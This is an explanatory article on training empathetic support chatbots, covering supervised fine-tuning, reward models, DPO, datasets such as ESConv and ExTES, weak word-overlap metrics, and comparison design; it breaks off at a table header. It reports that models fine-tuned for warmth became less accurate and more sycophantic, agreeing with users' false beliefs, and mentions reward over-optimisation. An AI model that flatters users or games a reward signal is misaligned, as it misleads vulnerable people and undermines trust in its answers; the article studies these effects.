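# Preference training for empathetic and supportive chatbots

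## What do supervised fine-tuning and preference training teach a chatbot?

A supportive chatbot is a program, built on a language model, that answers people who are upset, lonely or worried. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. After its initial training on very large amounts of text, the model can continue almost any conversation, including callous ones. Developers therefore train it further on material they have chosen for supportive conversation.

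That further training comes in two kinds, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference training. In SFT, the model learns to reproduce example replies word by word. Preference training covers every method that trains a model on comparisons or scores of replies. For example, a judge marks one reply as better than another, and training shifts the model towards the better one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes both steps for ChatGPT. The company first fine-tunes a model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then has the model write replies, rates them, and makes the highly rated ones more likely.

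Most builders of supportive chatbots have relied on supervised fine-tuning. It is unclear whether preference training adds anything that more example replies would not, and how far to trust the judgements behind it when the subject is somebody's distress.

### Two sets of conversations

*Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) named and defined the task of emotional support conversation. A seeker arrives with a negative emotion, its intensity rated from 1 to 5, and the problem causing it. The supporter knows none of this at the start. The conversation succeeds if the emotion is less intense at the end. Besides replying with empathy, the supporter has to find out what the problem is and help the seeker cope with it.

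An older dataset, EmpatheticDialogues, covers only the narrower skill. For *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*, Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018) hired 810 crowd workers in the United States and collected 24,850 conversations, averaging 4.31 utterances each. One worker, the speaker, picked an emotion word from a list of 32, described a situation in which they had felt that way, and then talked about it. A second worker, the listener, saw neither the word nor the description and had to respond only to what the speaker said. In one conversation, the speaker has been hearing strange noises around the house at night, and the listener says how scary that is and asks what it might be. The emotions range from "terrified" and "ashamed" to "proud" and "joyful", so a good part of the data doesn't involve distress. The emotion labels describe the speaker's situation, and the dataset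 has no grades for the listener's replies.

Liu and colleagues' dataset, ESConv, is smaller and much closer to the task: it has 1,053 conversations with 31,410 utterances, about 30 per conversation. The supporters were crowd workers too, but they had to pass a tutorial, and only 425 of 5,449 applicants did. The tutorial taught three stages (exploring the problem, comforting, and moving to action) adapted from Clara Hill's theory of helping skills. Hill's middle stage was insight, in which the helper leads the person to a new understanding of themselves. Liu and colleagues replaced it with comforting because reinterpreting someone's behaviour is risky when the helper is untrained. Before each message, the supporter chose one of eight strategy labels: question, restatement or paraphrasing, reflection of feelings, self-disclosure, affirmation and reassurance, providing suggestions, information,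 and others. Questions make up 20.9% of the supporters' utterances, suggestions 15.6%, and reflections of feelings 7.8%.

The version now in use is somewhat larger. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026) reports 1,300 dialogues, with 1,040 for training and 130 each for validation and testing. It also reports that 17.7% of supporter turns contain two or more strategies.

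A model that imitated ESConv perfectly would only be as good as the supporters in the dataset. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) points out that these supporters are trained peers, not counsellors. They often talk about their own lives, which professional norms discourage. *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), a review of the field, judges the dataset insufficient for real-world counselling.

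In ESConv, the seekers scored the supporter's helpfulness on a five-star scale after every two messages. Half of the 6,213 scores are five stars, and about 4% are one or two. The average intensity of the seekers' emotion fell from 4.04 to 2.14. Part of that fall is due to filtering, because Liu and colleagues kept fewer than half of their initial 2,472 conversations, and one of their criteria was that the seeker's emotion had improved.

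### Learning by imitation

Write $x$ for the conversation so far, $y$ for the example reply and $y_t$ for its $t$-th token. Let $\pi_\theta$ stand for the probabilities that the model assigns, given its current parameters $\theta$. The SFT loss, as *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) sets it out, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right].$$

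The loss for an example reply is the negative sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each token. A token with probability 0.9 adds 0.105 to the loss, and one with probability 0.1 adds 2.303. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss per example. *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations* (2025) applies this loss to ESConv, where $x$ is the dialogue so far and the seeker's answers to a pre-chat survey, and $y$ is what the supporter wrote next.

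The loss is limited because it includes only the tokens of the example reply. Probabilities have to add up to one, so when the example reply becomes more likely, something else becomes less likely, but the loss doesn't determine what. It doesn't distinguish between a reply that scolds the seeker and one that is just as kind as the example but worded differently, because neither appears in it.

Supervised fine-tuning can also make bad replies more likely, because they share vocabulary and tone with good ones. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) observed this in *ORPO* when they fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on the preferred replies from a collection of general chat comparisons. The model never trained on the rejected replies, but their probability rose along with that of the preferred ones. This was one small model on general chat, but the mechanism does not depend on the topic.

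Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *DecoupledESC*, similarly attribute errors in emotional support to the lack of negative examples in SFT. They fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on ESConv and found the same kinds of error that appear in a set of failed conversations from the ESConv project: strategies that don't suit the moment, missing empathy, premature changes of emotional tone, stock phrases, and misread emotions.

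Adding bad replies to the SFT data would train the model to produce them. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) tested SFT on the preferred replies from a general chat dataset, and on the preferred and dispreferred replies together. Both versions did worse than preference training on every measure reported. These results do not establish how SFT would perform with good examples. The paper suggests that the preferred replies may be poor examples to imitate because the dataset was designed for comparing replies.

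The choice of examples brings some judgement into SFT, as with the filter on ESConv. Similarly, *LLUMI* (Kim, Ajit and colleagues, 2026) took up to three of the highest-voted comments on each post in r/SuicideWatch, a support forum on Reddit, which gave 42,503 examples. But SFT does not use the discarded replies, so the model cannot learn how they differed from the ones that were kept.

### Learning from comparisons

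A preference pair consists of two replies to the same message, one marked as chosen and one as rejected. *Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models* (2025) shows how the same ratings can supply data for either SFT or preference training. It covers 2,000 openings from EmpatheticDialogues, each with one human reply and four from language models, and people scored every reply from 1 (bad) to 3 (good). Two replies that both scored 3 are good material for SFT, while a reply that scored 3 and a lower-scoring reply to the same opening could form a preference pair.

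To learn from pairs one needs an assumption about where preferences come from. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model: every reply has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a rater prefers one reply depends only on the difference between the two scores. With $y_w$ for the chosen reply and $y_l$ for the rejected one,

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

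Two replies with equal scores each have a 0.5 probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the probability to 0.73, and a three-point lead raises it to 0.95. Adding ten points to both scores leaves the probability unchanged. The model is convenient, but it makes the strong assumption that one score per reply works for all raters. If two people want different things from a supporter, the model treats their disagreement as noise.

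A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Developers usually take a language model and add a layer that outputs a single number. They then train it to make the observed choices as probable as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{R} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, trained reward models for counselling replies with exactly this loss.

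Developers can use a reward model to train the chatbot through reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. These replies are called on-policy data because they come from the model being trained. The training objective also includes a penalty that grows as the chatbot's probabilities move away from those of a frozen reference model, normally the chatbot as it was after SFT. A number called beta sets the strength of the penalty. Developers include it because the reward model is only accurate for replies like those it was trained on. Optimising too strongly for the score leads to over-optimisation, where the score rises while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

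Two algorithms are common for this step. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits the size of each update and uses an additional network, the critic, to estimate a reply's expected score. The critic takes extra memory and computing time (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic. It samples several replies to the same message and rewards those that score above the group's average. The score can also come from something other than a Bradley-Terry reward model. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO with an LLM judge, a language model that scores each reply. The judge applies a list of criteria that another model writes anew for each turn of the conversation.

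### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) arrives at the same trade-off by a shorter route. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a known result. For a given reward and a given beta, the best possible chatbot under the reinforcement learning objective takes the reference model's probability for each reply and multiplies it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, with a rescaling so that everything adds up to one. Solve that for the reward and you get

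$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward part is $Z(x)$, the rescaling term, which is a sum over every possible reply. But it depends only on the message, so it is the same for both replies in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores. It cancels. Write $\Delta(y)$ for the logarithm of the ratio in that formula, which is the change in a reply's log-probability relative to the reference model. What remains is a loss in the chatbot's own probabilities, with no reward model and no sampling during training:

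$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big].$$

A reply scores zero if the model being trained gives it the same probability as the reference model does. Raw probability would be a poor score because long replies have many tokens, which makes them improbable under any model. The ratio of the two models' probabilities shows how much more or less likely the reply has become since preference training began, and beta scales that change to give the score. Each update raises the probability of the chosen reply and lowers that of the rejected one, more strongly for pairs where the rejected reply still scores higher.

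### One pair by hand

Suppose a seeker writes, "My sister hasn't spoken to me since the funeral and I don't know what I did." One reply reflects the feeling: "You're grieving, and now you're shut out as well, without knowing why. What has the silence been like?" Another immediately gives advice: "Write her a letter and apologise. A walk every morning will help too." A rater marks the first reply as chosen and the second as rejected.

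Liu and colleagues warn that advice given before a supporter has explored the problem may fail to address it, and so may offend or even do harm. In *Roleplaying with Structure* (2025), two clinical experts compared pairs of therapist replies. Both faulted one reply as rushing and overwhelming, but they made opposite choices on another pair, so a preference label is a judgement that another competent person may not share.

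When DPO begins, the chatbot is an exact copy of the reference model, so both ratios are 1 and their logarithms are 0. The margin between the two replies is therefore 0, which makes the implied probability that a rater prefers the chosen reply 0.5 and the loss $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$.

After some training, say the log-probability of the chosen reply has gone up by 2 and that of the rejected reply has gone down by 3. The first is now about 7.4 times as likely as before, the second about a twentieth as likely. With a beta of 0.1, the value that Zhang, Eack and Chen used,

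$$\text{margin} = 0.1 \times \big(2 - (-3)\big) = 0.5, \qquad \sigma(0.5) = 0.62, \qquad -\log \sigma(0.5) = 0.474.$$

The implied preference probability has risen from 0.5 to 0.62, and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.474. The pair also affects the next update less, because its weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.38.

With beta at 0.5 and everything else unchanged, the margin is 2.5, the implied probability is 0.92 and the loss is only 0.079, so further training on this pair does little to move the chatbot away from the reference model. With a smaller beta, the same pair keeps moving the chatbot for longer, which is why a low beta permits more drift.

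A weakness of DPO is that its loss depends only on the margin between the two replies, so training can make the good reply less likely. Changes of −1 for the good reply and −6 for the rejected one give the same margin, and therefore the same loss, as +2 and −3. SFT, by contrast, directly makes the good reply more likely. For this or a related reason, some recipes combine SFT with preference training. Kim and colleagues added an SFT term to their DPO training, and ORPO, by Hong and colleagues, adds a mild penalty on the rejected reply to the SFT loss.

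A preference pair also doesn't record why one reply was preferred. The two replies to the grieving seeker differ in strategy and tone, and one ends with a question. The chatbot could learn any of these differences. *StageWell* (2026) notes that in support data generally, a chosen reply may be better in its strategy, its fit to the stage of the conversation, its safety or merely its wording, and the data rarely identify which. A chatbot that learned from our pair never to give advice would be wrong, because the third stage of a support conversation calls for advice.

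### Who decides which reply is better

Training with any of these formulas assumes the labels are correct. Swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in the pair above would train a chatbot that rushes to advice. The choice of labeller therefore matters, and the main options are lay raters, expert raters, users and LLM judges.

Some preference data comes from lay raters, who have no clinical training. Kim and colleagues recruited theirs on the paid-participant site Prolific and asked them to rate replies for readability, empathy, connection, actionability and safety. They averaged the five ratings and used the differences to create 675 preference pairs. Averaging is itself a decision about what counts as good support, because a very readable reply can score higher than a safer one. Huang and colleagues had three annotators judge each of their 2,800 pairs and used the majority choice to reduce the influence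 of any one rater. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) uses rankings from 335 people who have lived with mental health problems.

Expert raters are scarce and expensive, and the datasets they produce are small. *Eeyore* (2025), which describes a chatbot that plays a depressed patient rather than a supporter, collected 317 judgements from ten mental health professionals and kept 250 after filtering. A large company can afford more raters. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), over 170 clinicians wrote ideal responses, rated the safety of replies or gave advice. The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

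Only users know how a reply felt. They provide the star ratings in ESConv and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that OpenAI added as a reward signal for ChatGPT in April 2025. An outsider's rating is not a safe substitute. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) includes both kinds of rating for the same dialogues. In one printed example, a chat with someone excited about moving away, the user's preference score was 1 while the outsiders' average was 3.67. This is only one dialogue, but it shows how far apart the two ratings can be. Users' own ratings are also limited, because liking a reply is not the same as benefiting from it.

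Kim and colleagues built 4,390 preference pairs from r/SuicideWatch, many of them by pairing highly voted comments with poorly voted ones from the same thread. These votes are mostly from onlookers rather than feedback from the person who wrote the post, who is at most one voter among many. In other pairs, the rejected reply came from the researchers' own SFT model, and they ranked it below the top human comments without anyone comparing the two.

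LLM judges are cheap, and they produce much of what this field calls human preference data, with a few people checking a sample. For example, Zhang and colleagues built the counselling dataset PsyCoPref by having four language models reply to each of some 26,000 messages from people seeking help. GPT-4o then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on seven principles, including empathy and respect for the client's autonomy. Two replies became a pair if their average scores were at least one point apart. This produced 34,329 pairs for training and 2,324 for testing, which the paper calls "synthetic human preferences". Two psychotherapists then checked 200 pairs and agreed with each other on 174. One agreed with GPT-4o's label on 184 pairs and the other on 170.

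Those figures are good, but 200 pairs are about 0.5% of the dataset, and the one-point rule had already removed the close calls, where a therapist's judgement would be most useful.

In other projects, people guide or check an automated process. For DecoupledESC, Zhang and colleagues had three psychologists annotate examples of common errors. A language model then applied those examples to the rest of the data, which yielded 11,887 pairs of replies. *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) ranks replies by the outcomes of the simulated conversations that follow them. Two annotators checked 160 of its support pairs, and the paper reports a kappa of 0.67 (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect), counting the simulation's ranking as a third rater. When the annotators disagreed with the simulation, they had often called the pair a tie.

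Preference training doesn't even require a judge. *EmPO* (Sotolar, Formanek and colleagues, 2024) used the listener's real reply from EmpatheticDialogues as the chosen response and a random reply from a conversation with the opposite emotion label as the rejected one. A chatbot can learn from such pairs to match its reply to the speaker's emotion, but the pairs don't show which of two fitting replies would help more.

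## How far does more supervised data take a supportive chatbot?

ESConv has only 1,300 conversations, and larger human-written datasets are rare. *Multilingual KokoroChat* (2026) describes KokoroChat, a set of 6,589 Japanese counselling dialogues, as the largest open one. From about 2023, researchers who wanted more examples for supervised fine-tuning mostly had language models write them.

### Letting models write the conversations

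In *Building Emotional Support Chatbots in the Era of LLMs*, Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2023) started with 87 dialogues from existing datasets and websites, which they corrected by hand. They showed these to ChatGPT as examples and had it write both sides of about 1,000 new conversations, which served as examples for the next round. People reviewed every round, and fewer than 10% of the conversations needed changes. The resulting dataset, ExTES, has 11,177 conversations covering 36 situations and 16 support strategies. The ChatGPT calls cost about $210.

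Zheng and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a small model of the time, once on ESConv and once on ExTES. Fifty students discussed the same emotional problem with each chatbot. Overall, they preferred the ExTES version in 51% of comparisons and the ESConv version in 21%, with the rest tied. The lead was large for suggestions (57% to 21%) and comfort (49% to 14%), but small for identifying the problem (27% to 20%).

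The paper takes this as evidence that the quantity of data matters. It may well matter, but ExTES was also written by ChatGPT, covers more situations than ESConv, and has longer messages (26.0 words on average against 17.8). A third chatbot, trained on 1,000 conversations drawn from ExTES, would have separated the effect of quantity from the effects of these other differences.

The next dataset, ServeForEmo, was smaller and did slightly better. To build it, Ye, Xiang and colleagues (2024, *SweetieChat*) used three models. One played a seeker with a detailed background. Another, which they had fine-tuned on ESConv, chose a support strategy for each turn, and GPT-4o wrote the supporter's reply using that strategy. After filtering, 3,757 conversations remained.

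Ye and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on ServeForEmo, ESConv, ExTES and AugESC. Human judges who compared replies in 50 dialogues marginally preferred the ServeForEmo version to the versions trained on ExTES and AugESC, which are larger model-written datasets. Ten volunteers who chatted with the ServeForEmo and ExTES versions also rated the ServeForEmo version slightly higher. Ye and colleagues conclude that enlarging a dataset does not by itself improve results much. They found that the conversations in ExTES closely resemble one another, which would explain why adding thousands more of them helps little. In their list of limitations, they call scaling up SFT data "only a temporary solution" and name preference training as the next step.

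Model-written data also reflects the tendencies of the model that wrote it. Affirmation and reassurance make up 25.3% of the supporter's turns in ServeForEmo, compared with 15.4% in ESConv, even though a model trained on ESConv chose the strategies. Self-disclosure is less common, at 4.9% compared with 9.3%. A chatbot trained on this data learns to reassure more often than the human supporters in ESConv did, and SFT can increase strategy bias further.

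How much model-written dialogue is usable depends on who checks it and how strictly. *DiaCBT* (2025), a dataset of cognitive behavioural therapy sessions, kept 2,613 of the 3,600 model-written segments it screened. *Are You Listening to Me?* (Knob, Rigatti and colleagues, 2025) had ChatGPT continue 24 short conversations written by a communication expert. The mood improved over the conversations, as it did in the expert's own, but the expert found that the replies often lacked empathy. The study had only one judge and a very small sample, but it gives a reason not to take improved mood at the end of a conversation as proof that the supporter did well.

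### More examples or better ones?

In *Efficient-Empathy*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested whether discarding training examples from EmpatheticDialogues makes a chatbot worse. They had ChatGPT score each of the 40,250 examples from 0 to 10 for "sensibility" (attention to feelings) and for "rationality" (attention to logic and practical matters). They kept the 23,862 examples (59%) that scored above 5 for sensibility and below 5 for rationality, then fine-tuned three models on the selected examples and on the full set.

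All three models scored higher on every word-overlap measure when trained on the smaller set. For LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, the BLEU-1 score, which is roughly the percentage of a reply's words that also appear in the human listener's reply, rose from 21.23 to 22.34. Training on the subsets from two other thresholds, which kept 52% and 62% of the data, also gave better results than training on the full set. So the discarded examples did not help on this measure. It is less clear whether the emotional criterion caused the improvement, because showing that would require a comparison with a random 59% of the data.

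*Synth-Empathy* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), by largely the same team, varied the amount of model-written data. The team generated more than 250,000 replies to prompts from EmpatheticDialogues. They also fine-tuned a model on the original human replies, had it answer the same prompts, and kept a generated reply only if it was similar enough to that model's answer. Raising the similarity threshold left fewer examples. The table shows the results for one of their two generation prompts. CIDEr is a word-overlap score that gives more weight to rarer phrases.

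| Similarity threshold | Generated examples kept | CIDEr, Qwen1.5-7B | CIDEr, LLaMA-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 115,898 | 20.45 | 23.91 |
| 55 | 77,182 | 21.24 | 24.23 |
| 60 | 45,298 | 25.07 | 24.34 |
| 65 | 22,705 | 22.49 | 24.26 |
| 70 | 9,791 | 22.45 | 21.87 |

Both models do best at a threshold of 60, though for LLaMA the scores in the first four rows are nearly equal. Qwen scored 22.04 when fine-tuned on the human data alone, and it scored lower than that with the loosest filter, which let in the most generated examples. With the other prompt, Qwen scored 25.34 with 3,041 generated examples and 20.36 with 64,020.

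The rows of the table differ both in the number of examples and in how closely those examples resemble the human replies, so the table doesn't show the effect of quantity alone. The test also favours the filter, because the filter keeps replies that resemble EmpatheticDialogues and CIDEr scores the chatbot on that same resemblance.

Results from other datasets also hint that quality and coverage matter. *MentalChat16K* (2025) trained models on synthetic conversations, real interviews, or both. GPT-4 favoured the models trained only on synthetic conversations, although the combined set was larger, and human evaluators often, but not always, agreed. For *KMI* (2025), experts rated conversations with three copies of a Korean version of Llama 2, each fine-tuned on a different counselling dataset. The copy trained on KMI's motivational interviewing dialogues did best by a wide margin, and the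 other two tended to write overly long replies.

*TEA-Bench* (2026) tests support chatbots that can look up facts. Qwen3 models fine-tuned on good conversations from 60 scenarios made up fewer facts in those scenarios, but markedly more in the 21 scenarios they had not trained on. Another thousand conversations about the same 60 scenarios would probably not fix that.

### Why word overlap is a weak measure of empathy

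Much of this evidence rests on scores such as BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr, which count the words or phrases that a chatbot's reply shares with one human reply. They were designed for tasks such as translation and summarising, where a good output usually shares many words with a human-written reference. But a message about a bad day has many good answers, and most of them share few words with one another.

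In an example of this problem from Sun and colleagues, the speaker feels nostalgic when playing old games with a brother. The human listener answered, "Nice, me too, are you playing nintendo games?" One fine-tuned model replied, "What games do you play?" Two of its five words, "games" and "you", appear in the human reply. Untuned LLaMA-3 wrote a warm comment about reliving good times and the power of nostalgia, which shares almost no words with the human reply. Word overlap therefore favours the reply that ignores the feeling. The human reply doesn't say much about the feeling either, yet a model would have to match this crowd worker's quick answer to get a perfect score.

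Fine-tuning raises these word-overlap scores partly because it teaches the model to write like the dataset's listeners, in short and casual sentences. Sun and colleagues' final model, which combined two fine-tuned copies and trained further on the whole dataset, had a BLEU-4 score (based on runs of up to four words) of 4.22, about four times the 1.02 of untuned LLaMA-3. Human judges saw a much smaller difference. When three people compared the two models' replies to 200 prompts, the final model won 24.3% of the comparisons, lost 16.7%, and tied 59%. No human comparison tested training on the selected 59% of the data against training on the full set, so only word-overlap scores support the main claim about data selection.

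Human and automatic evaluations can give opposite results. In *Emotional Supporters often Use Multiple Strategies in a Single Turn* (2025), automatic scores favoured models trained on ESConv over GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which were not. Human judges preferred the two large untuned models on all five measures, and also preferred them to the human supporters in ESConv. The sample was small, with 25 dialogue histories and one reply per system for each, and a good single reply doesn't guarantee a good conversation. But if the result holds, SFT on ESConv would make a strong model worse, and more of the same data would not help.

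### When people compare models before and after fine-tuning

Small models might have more to gain, because they start from a lower level. *The Pursuit of Empathy* (BN, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on support for people with post-traumatic stress disorder. Its dataset, TIDE, has 10,000 short exchanges built around 500 invented clients. Claude Sonnet 3.5, a much larger model, wrote the supportive replies, and a clinical psychologist reviewed the material. The researchers fine-tuned eight models with between 0.5 and 5 billion parameters. Then 116 people in the United States rated the empathy of replies in six scenarios from 1 to 5.

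Across eight models and six scenarios, the fine-tuned model had a higher average rating than its untuned version in 22 of 48 comparisons and a lower one in 26. Chance could easily produce that split. The small models did not learn to match Claude from ten thousand examples of its writing, and Claude's replies beat theirs in 72 of 96 comparisons.

Results varied around the average. The larger of the small models gained most in the more complex scenarios, while the smallest gained mainly in simple ones. BN and colleagues suspect that the smallest models overfitted to the affirming style of the training data. They also found "Have you considered joining a support group" more than ten times across the replies. The models' automatic scores still rose after fine-tuning, which is why the paper's abstract reports a general improvement even though the count of wins shows none.

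The result could also understate what SFT adds. The tally counts even a tiny difference in average rating as a win, so it can miss a few large gains. The researchers also screened their raters partly by agreement with an LLM's ratings, which may have favoured the kind of reply that a large model writes. Human rankings in *MentalChat16K*, by contrast, clearly favoured fine-tuned models over their base versions. What SFT adds seems to depend heavily on the starting model and on whether the examples are better than what that model would have written without it.

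### What training for warmth costs

Training on more examples can also change behavior that nobody meant to train. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o, to sound warmer. They used only SFT, with no preference pairs or reward model. The training data came from 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, which contained 3,667 replies on a wide range of subjects. GPT-4o rewrote each reply in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same.

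Warmth rose sharply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so a few thousand examples are enough to produce a warm tone. This doesn't show how a larger set would do, because each pass repeated the same examples. Ibrahim and colleagues tested the models as they were after the second pass.

The tests were questions with known answers, covering trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Before fine-tuning, the models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across the tests. The warm versions made more mistakes on all four:

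| Test | Increase in error rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge (MedQA) | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories (Disinfo) | 5.4 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 4.9 |

With statistical controls, the increase in error rate averaged 7.43 points across models and tasks. It grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, which is the situation supportive chatbots are built for. When the user stated a false belief, such as that the capital of France is London, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. This sycophancy came from imitation alone, so developers can't prevent it just by avoiding preference training, which often gets the blame.

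Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations, including damage from fine-tuning. The warm versions did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877 for the originals, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

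In the most convincing check, the researchers rewrote the same conversations to be cold (direct, concise and emotionally neutral) and fine-tuned three of the models on them. These cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. So the warm style, or something else the warm rewriting introduced, caused the damage, rather than fine-tuning itself. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

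The experiment shows that training data can make a chatbot's replies warmer but less accurate, and that an empathy rating would not detect the loss of accuracy. It does not show that a supportive chatbot has to be inaccurate, because the training data consisted of general conversations with a warmer tone and contained no special examples of a supporter disagreeing kindly. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that such examples, perhaps from skilled therapists, might preserve both warmth and accuracy, but they did not test this.

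### The missing curve

The direct way to test how much more supervised data improves a supportive chatbot is to fine-tune the same model separately on, say, 500, 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 examples from one source, and have people rate each version. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this.

Such curves exist for other tasks. *SFT-TA* (2025) compares models fine-tuned on 100, 200, 300, 600 and 900 examples for thematic analysis, which means finding recurring themes in interviews and similar texts. Most of the improvement came between 100 and 300 examples, and after that more data mainly made the results more consistent from run to run. The same comparison would be easy to run for emotional support, though there is no reason to expect improvement to level off at the same point.

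The evidence on support is only partial. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) selects training examples from different-sized pools of EmpatheticDialogues and tests the resulting models on ESConv. A bigger pool did not always give a better score, but the score was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap rather than the quality of support.

Liang and colleagues came closer by comparing Qwen fine-tuned on EmpatheticDialogues alone with Qwen fine-tuned on the same data plus about 18,800 filtered, model-written examples. Across 200 prompts, human judges preferred the version with more data in 31% of comparisons and the other version in 19.8%, with ties in the remaining 49.2%. The additional SFT produced a real but modest gain. With only two dataset sizes, we can't tell whether another 18,800 examples would help as much, or at all.

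This gap affects how to read claims that preference training achieves more than SFT. Most such comparisons in this field train the SFT model on one dataset of one size, then add preference training and measure the difference. If more examples would still have improved the SFT model at that size, collecting more or better example replies instead might have produced the same benefit. A fair comparison would give both methods the same budget for collecting data and include at least one SFT model trained on a larger dataset.

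## Does direct preference optimisation beat supervised fine-tuning?

Several research groups have trained supportive chatbots with both methods and reported that DPO did better. Before crediting DPO with the difference, it helps to know what else could have caused it. A fair comparison keeps these things the same for both versions:

- The base model, because some models are much better at support before any further training.
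- The prompts, meaning the conversations that the chatbots learn to answer.
- The amount of data and training, which is often larger for DPO because it comes on top of SFT.
- The length of the replies. People and LLM judges tend to favour longer replies, as Sotolar and colleagues point out, and a chatbot can learn to write more without becoming more supportive.

The judge should also be a person or model that did not make the preference labels. Otherwise the test may only show that the chatbot has learned that judge's preferences. The comparison also needs a prompt-only baseline, which is the same model given good instructions without fine-tuning. If instructions work as well as DPO, there is little reason to train the model.

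### Searching for a better strategy

Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter*, made preference pairs by exploring many ways a conversation could go. They started with 100 dialogues from ExTES, the dataset that ChatGPT wrote, and merged its support strategies into eight. GPT-4o-mini played the seeker, the supporter, the planner that rated the strategies available for the next reply, and the judge that scored the replies.

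They used Monte Carlo tree search, which treats a conversation as a branching tree. Each branch is one strategy together with a reply that uses it. At each turn, the search follows the branch with the highest value of

$$Q + P\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{parent}}}}{N+1}.$$

$Q$ is the branch's average score so far, $P$ is the planner's rating of the strategy, converted to a probability, and $N$ is the number of times the search has visited the branch. $N_{\text{parent}}$ counts visits to the point where the branch starts. The second term is large for branches that the planner rates highly but the search has rarely tried, so the search doesn't keep returning to a branch that scored well early. From a new branch, GPT-4o-mini continues the conversation for a few turns, and the judge scores the supporter's replies. The search then uses the average of those scores to update every branch on the way back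 to the start.

The judge gives 0 to 4 points each for empathy ($E$), information ($I$), sounding human ($H$) and strategy ($S$). These combine into

$$R = \frac{E + I + H + 7S}{10} - 3.$$

Branches need an average above 0.5 to count as good. A reply with 4 points for strategy and 3 for everything else scores 0.7 and passes, while one with 3 for strategy and 4 for everything else scores 0.3 and fails. So a chatbot trained on the pairs mostly learns which strategies GPT-4o-mini rates highly.

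Zhao and colleagues kept the completed conversations in which every step scored well. They paired each good reply with low-scoring alternatives from the same point in the conversation. The resulting dataset, ESC-Pro, has 423 conversations, with 3,113 preferred replies and 8,157 rejected ones.

Three crowd workers checked 100 of the pairs. They judged the preferred reply to have the better strategy in 61% of comparisons and the worse one in 15%. They found the preferred reply more empathetic in only 46% of comparisons, and the rejected reply more empathetic in 33%.

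In one printed example, a seeker whose marriage is ending asks how to start healing. The preferred reply is 73 words of encouragement and general advice. One rejected 20-word reply offers to work it out together and asks for one small step the seeker could take that week. Many people would choose the shorter one. Across the dataset, preferred replies average 29 words and rejected ones 23, so a chatbot trained on these pairs could partly learn to write longer replies.

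### What the search achieved

Zhao and colleagues trained three models with DPO on ESC-Pro and with SFT on examples drawn from ESC-Pro. They did this once updating all of each model's parameters and once using LoRA, which instead trains a small set of added parameters.

Strategy F1 and strategy bias measure how well each model chose strategies on test conversations. F1 combines how often the model is right when it picks a strategy with how often it picks that strategy when it should. It is averaged over the eight strategies, and a perfect score is 100. Bias is lower when the model's mistakes don't favour particular strategies.

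| Model and type of training | F1: untrained | F1: SFT | F1: DPO | Bias: untrained | Bias: SFT | Bias: DPO |
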